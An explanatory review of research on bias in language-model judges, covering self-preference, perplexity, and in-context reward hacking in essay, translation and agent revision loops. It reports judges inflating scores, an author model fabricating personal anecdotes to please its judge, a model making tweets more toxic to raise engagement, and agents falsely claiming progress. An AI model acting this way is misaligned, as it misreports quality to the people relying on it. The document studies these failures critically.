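The familiarity explanation predicts the same result, though. A replacement synonym is often a word the model was less likely to write, so it both disguises the author and makes the text less predictable. It may also make the answer read a little worse, and in these cases any vote against the judge's own answer counts as an improvement, whatever the reason. Separating the explanations would require edits that change recognition but not predictability, or the other way round.

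### Familiarity and perplexity

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token and then choosing one, usually a likely one. It can also assign probabilities to the tokens of a text that somebody else wrote. *Perplexity* turns these into a single number that is low when the model finds the text predictable. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

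A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because models tend to generate tokens to which they assign high probability. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three tokens from its own essay. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to three tokens from another writer's essay, the product is 1/1,000 and the perplexity is 10.

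In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether this explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena in which people had voted on two models' answers to the same question. Eight of the models that had written answers also served as judges.

GPT-4 appeared to be the most biased. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The paper's bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.52.

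That score doesn't fully remove the effect of quality. For example, a hypothetical judge might always be right and have written the better answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. If voters make a mistake in 10% of pairs, they choose the other model's answer 180 times, and half of those votes are wrong. The judge agrees with only 90 of those 180 votes, but with 810 of the 820 votes for its own answers. Its bias score is therefore 0.49, even though it has no self-preference. GPT-4 was in a similar position, since people preferred its answer in about 88% of the pairs used to calculate its score.

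The perplexity test is more informative. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Human votes are a useful baseline because predictable text may be clearer. Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Koala 13B and an Open Assistant model all favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

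The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For these four judges, an answer with a given perplexity advantage won about equally often in both groups. Other models' answers therefore did as well as the judge's own when they were equally predictable. This is hard to explain if the judges favoured their own answers because they recognised them.

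However, the test excluded GPT-4, the judge with by far the highest bias score, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found the same preference for predictable text, but the dataset contained no human votes on those models' own answers.

In the individual GPT-4 verdicts examined, the competing answers differed more in manner than in accuracy. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer. It may have favoured the disclaimer because it was predictable, or because its training had taught it that a good answer includes one.

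A larger and more recent experiment supports part of the familiarity explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compare answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from other models in its family. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

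Text from their own family was also much more predictable to these judges. Their average log-probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the same family and about 4 for the rest. The odds that an answer won were about 35% higher if the judge came from its family. Controlling for predictability reduced this to about 12%, which was still statistically significant. Adding human verdicts on quality, for the comparisons that had them, didn't reduce the family effect.

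Awuni and colleagues caution that this shows an association and not a cause. Model family and predictability are so closely linked that predictability could be a proxy for something else that related models share. Still, the finding suggests that the 2024 result has held up reasonably well as a partial explanation. The stronger claim by Wataoka and colleagues, that perplexity is the essence of the bias, has less support, because a family effect remained after Awuni and colleagues accounted for perplexity.

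### Style and training data

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, but not which features make it predictable. *Beyond the Surface* examines two possible sources, style and training. It measures self-preference with its *DBG score*, the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that a panel of three other LLMs awards to them.

To test style, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair, making them either "attractive" or humorous. They also removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test. Examples of the scores, in percentage points, are:

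| Judge | Rewritten style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The scores fell by 30% to 62%. The rewriting changed the meaning of the answers very little, at least according to a comparison of their numerical representations, so style seems to matter. The remaining preference could come from the answers' content or from traces of style that survived the rewriting.

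A low score can also mean that the two answers have become more equal in quality. If the panel prefers a weak model's answers in only 10% of comparisons and the model picks at random when it judges, its DBG score is 40 points. If DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the weak model's answers and the panel then prefers them 30% of the time, the score drops to 20 with no change in the judge. Roytburg and colleagues found the same problem with hard questions, and it probably affects small models most. Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points when paired with Llama 3.1 70B, which looks more like poor judging than self-preference, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1.

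In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The official assistant versions, which Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data with different methods, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Shared data probably made the models write more alike and also agree more as judges, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

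Assistant training can't be the only source, though, because the base versions also favoured their own answers. In one pairing, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points and the assistant version scored 0.2. The base version is also a less capable judge, so some of that difference may again come from poor judgement.

*Beyond the Surface* examines the models' internals in most detail when it analyses *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a text. The paper compares the basic and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B while each judges answers written by both. Both versions gave more attention to the assistant version's answers, which were generally better, but each gave its own answers more attention than the other version gave them.

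That fits the idea that judges process their own text differently, but it is weak evidence that this difference affects their verdicts. It comes from two closely related models, and the researchers didn't alter the attention to see whether the verdict would change. A judge could also attend more to an answer because it had already started to prefer it.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that accept images write captions for 4,500 pictures, then score their own and each other's captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models, such as those in the LLaVA family, also favoured each other, which Koyama and colleagues tentatively attribute to reused components and overlapping training data.

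Their scores measure how unusual a judge's opinion of its own captions is, but not how many extra points the judge gives them. InternVL2.5 8B scored 3.02, so it rated its own captions about three standard deviations higher than the average judge did. If the other judges nearly agreed, even a small difference in points could produce that score.

Awuni and colleagues found no effect of style when they measured style as overall similarity between texts. They note that their measure mostly captures broad meaning and tone, and may miss habits such as lists, headings and hedging, which a rewrite would remove.

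### A shared taste for model-written text

Everything so far assumes that a judge specifically favours its own text. Żatuchin tested this with data from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. Every model chose the machine-written product descriptions far more often than human judges did.

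Because the same five models were both writers and choosers, the results form a five-by-five grid for each type of item. Żatuchin split each cell of the grid into parts:

share of wins = average + appeal of this writer to all choosers + this chooser's liking for model text + γ (if writer and chooser are the same model) + random error

Here γ, the *own-model premium*, is the average win rate when a model chose between its own text and a human's, minus the average when it chose between another model's text and a human's. To see how easily chance could produce such a difference, Żatuchin recalculated γ under all 120 ways of matching choosers to writers.

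| Items | Own-model premium (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 | −2.6 to +5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | −1.0 | −4.6 to +2.7 |
| Films | +5.4 | −1.3 to +12.1 |
| All three | +1.9 | −0.8 to +4.6 |

None of these is statistically significant. The preference the models share is much larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Human raters who compared the models' choices with their own would see a large bias towards machine-written text, but most of it wouldn't be self-preference.

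The self-preference premium in these data looks highly significant if each of the 21,828 choices counts as an independent observation, but the cells of the grid vary about four times as much as that assumption allows. GPT-3.5, for example, chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run and 70% in another. More choices by the same five models can't remove this variation, so a better experiment would need more models.

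The combined analysis of all five models had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. The models are older ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B), so the result is weak evidence about current judges. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this as a competing interest, though the underlying counts are public.

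Żatuchin found one comparable grid with the opposite result. In a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, four models answered questions using two background passages, one from a search and one that a model had written. The own-model premium was 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes will usually repeat claims the model would make anyway, so this may be a preference for content that matches those claims instead of familiar prose. An essay judge could have the same preference, since its own essays presumably make arguments that it would rate as convincing.

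### Average bias and individual judges

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Żatuchin. It tested 20 mostly newer models on 100 everyday tasks and found a significant bias in 17 of the models.

They started by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer on a ten-point scale. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders, and the researchers calculated:

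bias = (share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times) − (share of pairs without its own answer in which it chose a preselected answer both times)

The second share is a baseline, because a judge that often changes its verdict when the answers swap places will rarely choose any answer twice. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +30.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of +22.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme with −22.9. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

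Those results conflict with Żatuchin's less than they appear to. The simple average of the 20 biases is +1.7 points, close to Żatuchin's +1.9, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Żatuchin tested whether models favour themselves *on average*, and large biases in opposite directions would mostly cancel out. The older data provide only a little evidence against such biases. The model that most favoured a writer's text was the writer itself in 4 of 15 cases, and chance alone would give 3.

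Żatuchin's judges also always chose between a model's text and a human's, where a strong preference for machine-written prose leaves less room for a preference between models to affect the choice. Yang and colleagues compared models' texts directly with each other, so small differences in style could decide the outcome.

But the largest difference is probably how the two studies handle a text's general appeal. Żatuchin subtracts it using other choosers' responses to the same writer. Yang and colleagues rely on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini to match the answers, and their baseline can't correct for appeal that those scores miss. If judges in general like bullet points more than GPT-5 and Gemini do, a model that uses them constantly will seem to favour itself, just as a judge that likes and writes long answers would. Żatuchin's analysis would subtract the shared preference for bullet points,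 so it wouldn't count as self-preference.

The quality scores are also fairly rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts sorted a sample of difficult cases by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. Seven of the 20 judges, including two of the eight that favoured themselves, chose the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the quality difference was large, so their bias scores don't mean much.

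Yang and colleagues reduced the bias in four models that favoured themselves by an average of 31.5%. They had the judge choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. They suggest that this makes it harder for one stylistic cue to influence the whole verdict. Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't reliably reduce the bias.

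The data could also show how much of the bias is specific to the judge. If LongCat chooses its own answers in 74% of pairs and the other 19 models choose them about as often on the same pairs, the explanation is a shared preference. If the others choose them much less often, LongCat has a preference of its own. Comparing equally predictable answers would then show whether familiarity explains that preference.

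## The essay experiment with equal and unequal histories

In the experiments so far, the judge read each text with no conversation before it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran a revision loop on college application essays and varied how many past iterations the author and the judge could each read. GPT-3.5's scores diverged from human scores when both roles read the same history. When one role read more history than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

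The second result is odd, because the judge has no way of knowing what the author has read.

### Essays, prompts and raters

Pan and colleagues started with a public collection of personal essays that students wrote for college applications. They removed material about particular colleges and anything that could identify the writer, which left 23 essays. The collection dates from 2019, so the students almost certainly wrote without an LLM.

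The rubric had four items: style, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and conventions such as grammar and punctuation. It also described each range of scores. For depth, "superficial generalizations" belonged in the 4–6 range, while a 9 or 10 required original ideas and deepening insight. The judges and the human raters scored each item from 1 to 10 and then gave an overall score on the same scale. To calibrate the models, the researchers added two scored sample essays, one from a well-known writing guide and one of poorer quality.

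The author and the judge were always the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with different instructions. The judge's prompt was written as a request from a college student who would use the feedback to revise. It asked for suggestions even if the essay was already good, and it asked for the written feedback before the scores. The author's prompt ended with a reminder to edit the essay instead of just copying it. Neither prompt mentioned that the other party was an LLM.

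The judge scored the student's essay, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this for five revisions. Each *trajectory* therefore had six essays, counting the original (draft 0). The judge and the author could each read either one or three past iterations, which made four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced 92 trajectories, for a total of 920 revised essays.

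Pan and colleagues recruited 23 human raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They first graded trial essays of known high or low quality. Three raters graded each essay without seeing the conversation behind it. No rater saw two essays from the same trajectory, so raters could not give a draft a higher score for improving on the previous one.

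The raters may still have recognised stories they had already read. Three ratings for each of 920 essays comes to about 120 essays per rater, and all of those essays derive from the same 23 originals. An average rater would therefore have read each student's story about five times, in versions from different trajectories. Because the researchers assigned essays at random, this repetition probably added noise to the human scores without favouring early or late drafts.

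### Splitting the gap in two

If the online judge scores the fifth revision two points higher than the humans do, the history may have nothing to do with it. The judge might simply be lenient, or it might like its own prose. Pan and colleagues therefore also had an offline judge score each essay on the same rubric, without the history. The score gap then splits into two parts:

online − human = (offline − human) + (online − offline)

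With invented numbers:

| Draft | Human | Offline judge | Online judge | Offline − human | Online − offline | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The first part is the model's error when it has only the text. It includes leniency, self-preference, and errors caused by any feature of the essay that misleads this particular model. The second part is the effect of the history on the judge. The human score cancels out of the second part, so a researcher could measure it without hiring raters. On draft 0 it should be zero apart from random variation, since no history exists yet.

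In the invented example, the judge has a small, steady bias of its own, and the conversation adds four times that much bias by the last draft.

A judge with the history can see whether the author has addressed its earlier criticism. This shouldn't raise the score, because the rubric measures the essay's quality, not how much it has improved.

History also affects the author, who writes a different essay after reading three old drafts than after reading one, and this can change all three scores. The second part of the split measures only how history affects the judge after the essay is written.

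### What happened to GPT-3.5's scores

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the students' original essays similar scores. Over the five revisions, the online judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores stalled and fell for the last draft. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. Pan and colleagues present these results mostly as curves, without a table of averages, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their exact size.

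The first part of the gap was small, and most of it was in the second. GPT-3.5 wasn't especially lenient toward the students, and it didn't give its own rewrites much extra credit when it read them alone. This is a little surprising, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured its own answers. However, the effect they found would be too small to detect with 23 essays scored on a ten-point scale.

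The four settings differed as follows:

| Past iterations the author reads | Past iterations the judge reads | Gap between GPT-3.5 as online judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 3 | larger |
| 1 | 3 | not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | not statistically significant |

Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the history matters more than its length. They argue that in both unequal settings one role has more to read than in the 1-and-1 setting, and neither has less. If the amount of history caused the inflation, the unequal settings should have shown at least as much of it as the 1-and-1 setting did. Length seemed to matter only when both roles had the same history. In that case, three iterations produced a wider gap than one.

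One past iteration is apparently enough for inflation to build up. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu et al., 2024) also reports growing inflation in a setup where each step used only the latest draft or feedback.

### Two meanings of in-context reward hacking

*Reward hacking* usually refers to a problem in training. A developer trains a model to score highly on an automatic measure that captures only part of what the developer wants, and the score keeps rising after quality stops improving. Pan and colleagues use *in-context reward hacking* to mean a loop in which the judge's scores diverge from human scores on the same rubric.

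*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), published at about the same time by a different Pan, uses the term more broadly, for cases where a model pursuing an objective during use creates harmful side effects. In its example, an LLM tasked with increasing Twitter engagement retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The gain in engagement is real, and the harm comes from the toxicity, which nobody asked the model to control. The essay experiment involves only one quantity, which the judge misjudges.

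A loop can have either problem without the other, and GPT-4's sample trajectory in the essay paper seems to have the second. The student's original essay was a page of general advice about happiness. The judge asked for personal anecdotes, so the author added a lonely semester "during my college years", although the student was only applying to college, and later a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. Neither was in the original. The judge's score for depth rose from 6 to 10 over three revisions.

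Human raters who saw only one of these drafts couldn't have known that the stories were made up, and might have liked them too. An honest applicant couldn't use an essay with invented stories even if the score gap were zero.

### GPT-4 and the rubric items

GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the effect. Its online scores were higher than the human scores, which lagged behind in the middle of the trajectory but rose toward the end. The two therefore didn't move in opposite directions, as they had with GPT-3.5. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, and leave the question to later work.

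That may be right, since GPT-4 presumably wrote better revisions. The scale's upper limit could also explain some of the difference. In the sample trajectory, GPT-4's item scores averaged 6.4 for the original essay and 8.0, 9.2 and 10 for the next three drafts, then 9.8 for the last two. A judge that has already given a 10 can't score any higher, so if the human scores keep rising, the gap narrows even if the judge hasn't improved. One trajectory isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

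For GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric item on which the human scores and the online judge's scores both kept rising. On style, depth and detail, the human scores rose for about one revision and then rose little or not at all, and in some cases fell, while the judge's scores kept rising.

It makes sense that GPT-3.5 can both correct grammar and recognise correct grammar. The split resembles the one that Mikhailov and colleagues found between subjective and checkable criteria. The item results don't show why the history inflates scores, because any influence on a judge will probably change its rating of "depth" more than its rating of comma use.

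### Six drafts of one essay

The paper's appendix includes a complete GPT-3.5 trajectory from the setting in which both roles read three past iterations. The essay is about a student who had dreamed for four years of leading a choral speaking team. One rainy morning, almost nobody came to practice. A quotation on a bookmark persuaded the student to inspire the team instead of forcing it. The team then had lunch together and went on to finish in the top three.

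The table shows the judge's scores for each draft. The average is the plain mean of the five items. (The judge also scored originality, which isn't in the four-item rubric.)

| Draft | Change from the previous draft | Does the feedback suggest improvements? | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | student's original | yes | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 |
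| 1 | most sentences reworded | yes | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 2 | first paragraph reworded, two sentences added at the end | no | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 3 | none | yes | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |
| 4 | one sentence cut and two added at the end | no | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | one sentence added at the end | yes | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |

The largest jump in score comes with the first revision, a paraphrase that keeps the events, their order and the quotation. The score for details rises from 5 to 8, and the judge praises the "vivid sensory descriptions" it had previously found lacking, although the revision adds hardly any. Where the student wrote of feeling "a shadow enveloping me", the author wrote of an overwhelming sense of disappointment, which is arguably less vivid.

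In the second revision, the author left the five middle paragraphs untouched. The judge had asked for deeper reflection, and the author added two sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and the importance of building trust. The depth score rose from 7 to 9. By the rubric's descriptions, those sentences look more like the superficial generalisations of the 4–6 range than the original thought required for a 9.

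Draft 3 is identical to draft 2. The judge was instructed to always make suggestions, but it had no criticism of draft 2. The author therefore had nothing to act on and returned the same essay, even though it had been instructed not to copy. The judge then repeated its previous paragraph of praise word for word, added a second paragraph requesting more specifics, and lowered the average by 0.6.

From draft 2 onward, the average score is 8.6 whenever the feedback contains no suggestions and 8.0 whenever it does, although the text barely changes. Drafts 3 and 5 have the same five scores. The judge writes its feedback before its scores, so the scores probably depend in part on whether it has just written something critical. By this stage, the scores seem to contain very little information about the essay.

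The author also didn't really follow the advice. After draft 3, the judge asked for details about how the student had built trust. The author added two sentences about a "leadership philosophy" but no such details, and the score for details rose from 7 to 8. After draft 5, the judge again asked for specifics about the lunches and the practice session.

This single trajectory was chosen as an illustration, and the appendix doesn't give the human scores for it. Like the average results, it rises steeply early on and then plateaus. The same judge also happened to score the same text twice, with a longer history the second time, and gave it a lower score. The sampling was random enough that a single case means little, but the drop is a reason not to assume that more history always raises scores.

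### Why a shared history might matter

The judge reads one past iteration and a new essay both in the 1-and-1 setting and in the setting where the author reads three past iterations. If the first setting produces a gap and the second really doesn't, the author's longer history must have changed the essays, and an explanation that concerns only the judge's reading can't account for the difference.

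Four explanations are worth comparing on this basis:

| Explanation | Where inflation should appear |
|---|---|
| The author and judge misread the rubric in the same way | in the offline judge's scores too, if the flaw is in the text |
| Role instructions fade as the history grows | wherever a role has a long history, and least in the 1-and-1 setting |
| The judge anchors on its earlier scores | wherever the judge can read earlier scores, whatever the author reads |
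| The judge gives credit for following its advice | in all four settings |

Pan and colleagues favour shared misreading as the explanation. The author and judge are the same model, so they have the same weaknesses, and the author makes changes that the judge wrongly scores as improvements. Over several rounds, the essay drifts toward what the researchers call a shared adversarial example, a text that both roles wrongly treat as good.

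The offline judge's scores are evidence against this explanation. The offline judge is the same model as the online judge and uses the same rubric, so an essay that misleads one should mislead the other. But GPT-3.5's offline scores stayed close to the human scores, so the essays alone weren't enough to mislead the model.

The explanation can still hold if the misreading develops during the conversation. The judge asks for deeper reflection, the author adds a sentence that announces some reflection, and the judge decides that its request has been met. After a few rounds, the judge takes "depth" to mean whatever it has been asking for, while a judge that reads the essay without that history still follows the rubric. Two roles with different histories might also settle on different definitions, which would explain why sharing history matters. It is less clear why two extra old drafts would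 be enough to end the agreement when the roles still share the latest one.

The idea of fading instructions comes from a remark in the same paper. The system message tells each model whether it is the author or the judge, but it makes up less of the prompt as the dialogue grows, so a judge might stop acting as a critic. The wider gap at 3-and-3 than at 1-and-1 fits this idea, but the other results don't. The gap still appeared in the 1-and-1 setting, where the history is capped at one iteration and the system message's share of the prompt stops shrinking almost at once. In the unequal settings, one of the roles had a longer history, yet the gap wasn't significant. Both prompts also end with a fresh instruction to give feedback or to edit. Fading instructions may contribute to the gap, but they are unlikely to be the main cause.

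The evidence for anchoring is stronger, though it comes from a different setup. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models repeatedly score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. The first version of the prompt contained only the task, the rubric and the answer. The second also labelled the answer as a revision. The third added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The third version lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the answers stayed the same, the context must have caused the drop.

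In the essay loop, anchoring would at first slow the rise in scores rather than inflate them, because the earlier scores are mostly lower than the current one. Scores for the choral speaking essay, for example, climbed from 5.8 to 7.6 to 8.6. Once the scores are high, however, anchoring could keep them there while the essays get worse, which is roughly what happened at the end of the GPT-3.5 trajectories. The judge also copied a paragraph of praise from one round to the next, which suggests an even simpler form of anchoring, in which the model repeats its own earlier output.

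The exact value of the earlier score may not matter much. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave one creative-writing answer an average of 5.00 without any label, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. Earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had nearly the same effect. The judge may have been responding more to the earlier failure than to the specific number. All the earlier scores in the experiment were failing ones, so it doesn't show how a run of 8s and 9s would affect the judge.

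The unequal settings are evidence against anchoring as an explanation for the *differences* between settings, because the judge could read at least one earlier score in all four.

The most intuitive explanation, at least to anyone who has supervised a student, is that the judge gives credit for following its advice. It asks for a change and raises the score when the change is made, whether or not the essay got better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a closely related effect *refinement-aware bias*, and proposes measuring it with 500 questions by comparing a judge's score for a refined answer alone with its score for the same answer shown alongside the original. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the text is identical and only a label such as "this is the third improved draft" is added or removed.

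There is little evidence that this bias raises scores. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes research on it as limited. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers gave rejected papers higher scores after revisions based on LLM reviews. The average rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by LLMs and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by people. The revisions may have improved the papers. Rejection also selects for papers with unluckily low first scores, so their second scores would tend to be higher anyway. The papers by people gained slightly more, although self-preference should mainly help the papers by LLMs. A reviewer that rewards revisions for following advice should do so for both.

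In the probe by Kapetanovic and colleagues, calling an answer a revision lowered its score. But the prompt contained no earlier advice that the judge could see the author following, so the probe isn't a fair test of this explanation.

In the essay experiment, the author always received the latest feedback and the judge could always read at least one past round. The judge could therefore see its advice followed in all four settings. If it inflates scores simply because it gives credit for followed advice, inflation should appear in all four. A more detailed version of this explanation might account for lower inflation in one of the unequal settings. When the judge reads three iterations and the author reads one, the author may undo a change the judge requested two rounds earlier, and the judge can detect this and give less credit. In the other unequal setting, the author can read everything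 the judge can, so there is no obvious reason for the credit to disappear.

So the results in the unequal settings are hard to explain by fading instructions, anchoring, or simple credit. A misreading that develops during the conversation fits them best, partly because that explanation is vague enough to fit most results. There may also be no difference between the settings to explain.

### How firm the comparison is

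A significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another don't show that the two gaps differ. For example, if the gap were 1.0 points in the equal setting and 0.6 points in the unequal setting, each with a standard error of 0.4, only the first would be significant at the 5% level. But the difference between them would be 0.4 points, with a standard error of nearly 0.6 if the two estimates are independent, which is well within chance. Pan and colleagues don't report a test of this difference. All four settings began with the same 23 essays, so a paired test would have been possible and more sensitive.

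The experiment is also small, with twenty-three essays and one trajectory for each essay in each setting. The author and judge both chose their words partly at random, and one unlucky draft, such as the one that GPT-3.5 returned unchanged, can change the rest of a trajectory. The researchers don't report how closely the three human raters agreed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found poor agreement between trained raters on subjective criteria, and judging personal essays is highly subjective.

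This design allows a rough check for noise. All four settings are the same experiment until the author writes the second revision, because no role has more than one past iteration to read before then. Any difference between their scores for draft 1 must be due to chance, so a later difference of about the same size is only weak evidence of a real effect.

The unequal histories also aren't very different, because the role with one past iteration sees the most recent one, which the role with three also sees. In a stricter test, the two roles would share no history, for instance if the judge started fresh in every round while the author kept its full history.

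A narrower gap can also come from either lower scores by the online judge or higher scores by the humans. If an author that reads three iterations writes better essays, the gap will shrink even if the judge is just as generous. One way to tell which happened would be to collect the essays from all four settings and have the same model score each one with no history, with one past iteration and with three. The offline judge already provides the scores with no history.

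Pan and colleagues never paired a judge with a writer that was a different model, so their experiment can't show whether the history amplifies self-preference or makes the judge lenient toward any writer it has advised. The offline scores suggest that GPT-3.5 had little self-preference to amplify, which points toward general leniency but doesn't confirm it. The claim about equal and unequal histories is specific to GPT-3.5.

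The finding that the online judge's scores differ from those of both the humans and the offline judge is better supported. It is based on scores for the same essays rather than a contrast between small groups, and the difference grows over several revisions.

### Work on newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and no published study appears to have tested whether equal histories still inflate scores more than unequal ones in models from 2025 or 2026.

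*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) is the closest later study. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote a small data science project and revised it twice in response to a grader's comments. Every model graded both itself and every other model, a pairing the essay experiment lacked. Average scores rose from 59% to 76%. Models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other graders did.

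General leniency should roughly cancel out of that figure, because every model serves as both writer and grader. But the writer had revised the project twice to satisfy that grader, and other graders might have asked for different changes, so some of the 9 points could reflect tailoring instead of self-preference. Alexander had all seven models grade the final project from every run, so one could separate the two effects by checking how a model scores its own projects after another model has guided the revisions.

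The graders received only the current files, the rubric and a report on whether the code ran. This made them closer to offline judges, so the study can't measure what a history would add. When the same grader scored the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the change from one round to the next was within this noise.

Park and Choi (2026) study a setting closer to that of an online judge in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a preliminary draft. Their agent repeatedly changed a product and claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although a simulated user found no improvement, or a decline, in 56% of them. Their strongest judge read the full text, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. They didn't vary the history, so its effect on the verdicts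 is unknown, and they checked the verdicts against a program rather than a person. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also examines whether scores rise without real progress, in this case when three frontier models repeatedly optimise code, and uses held-out tasks to measure progress.

Park and Choi also gave the same judge a task whose success could be verified from the output itself, and it no longer accepted any false progress. GPT-3.5's scores for grammar and punctuation, the easiest item in the essay rubric to check, remained similarly reliable.

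## The translation experiment in which the judge sees only the latest draft

In the loop that *Pride and Prejudice* tests, the judge gets only the current text, so it can't anchor on old scores or detect that the author followed its feedback. Its scores still moved further from the human scores over ten rounds. A likely reason is that this loop, unlike the essay experiment, keeps a revision only if the model itself scores it higher than the draft it would replace.

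### How the loop works

The experiment uses the self-refinement loop of Madaan and colleagues with two changes. The author, like the judge, no longer sees earlier drafts, and reads only the latest one and its feedback. If a revision doesn't score higher than the old draft, the next round starts again from the old draft.

Xu and colleagues ran this loop with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. They used three tasks, each with its own standard for checking the judge:

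| Task | Material | Judge's score | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo | 0 for a perfect translation, minus 1 per minor error and 5 per major error, down to −25 | an automatic metric, plus one human rater for some of the Yoruba |
| Writing with required words | 100 lists of about 30 words | 1 if the judge finds no word missing, otherwise 0 | a program that searches for the exact words |
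| Mathematics | 100 competition-style problems | 1 if the judge accepts the solution, otherwise 0 | the answer key |

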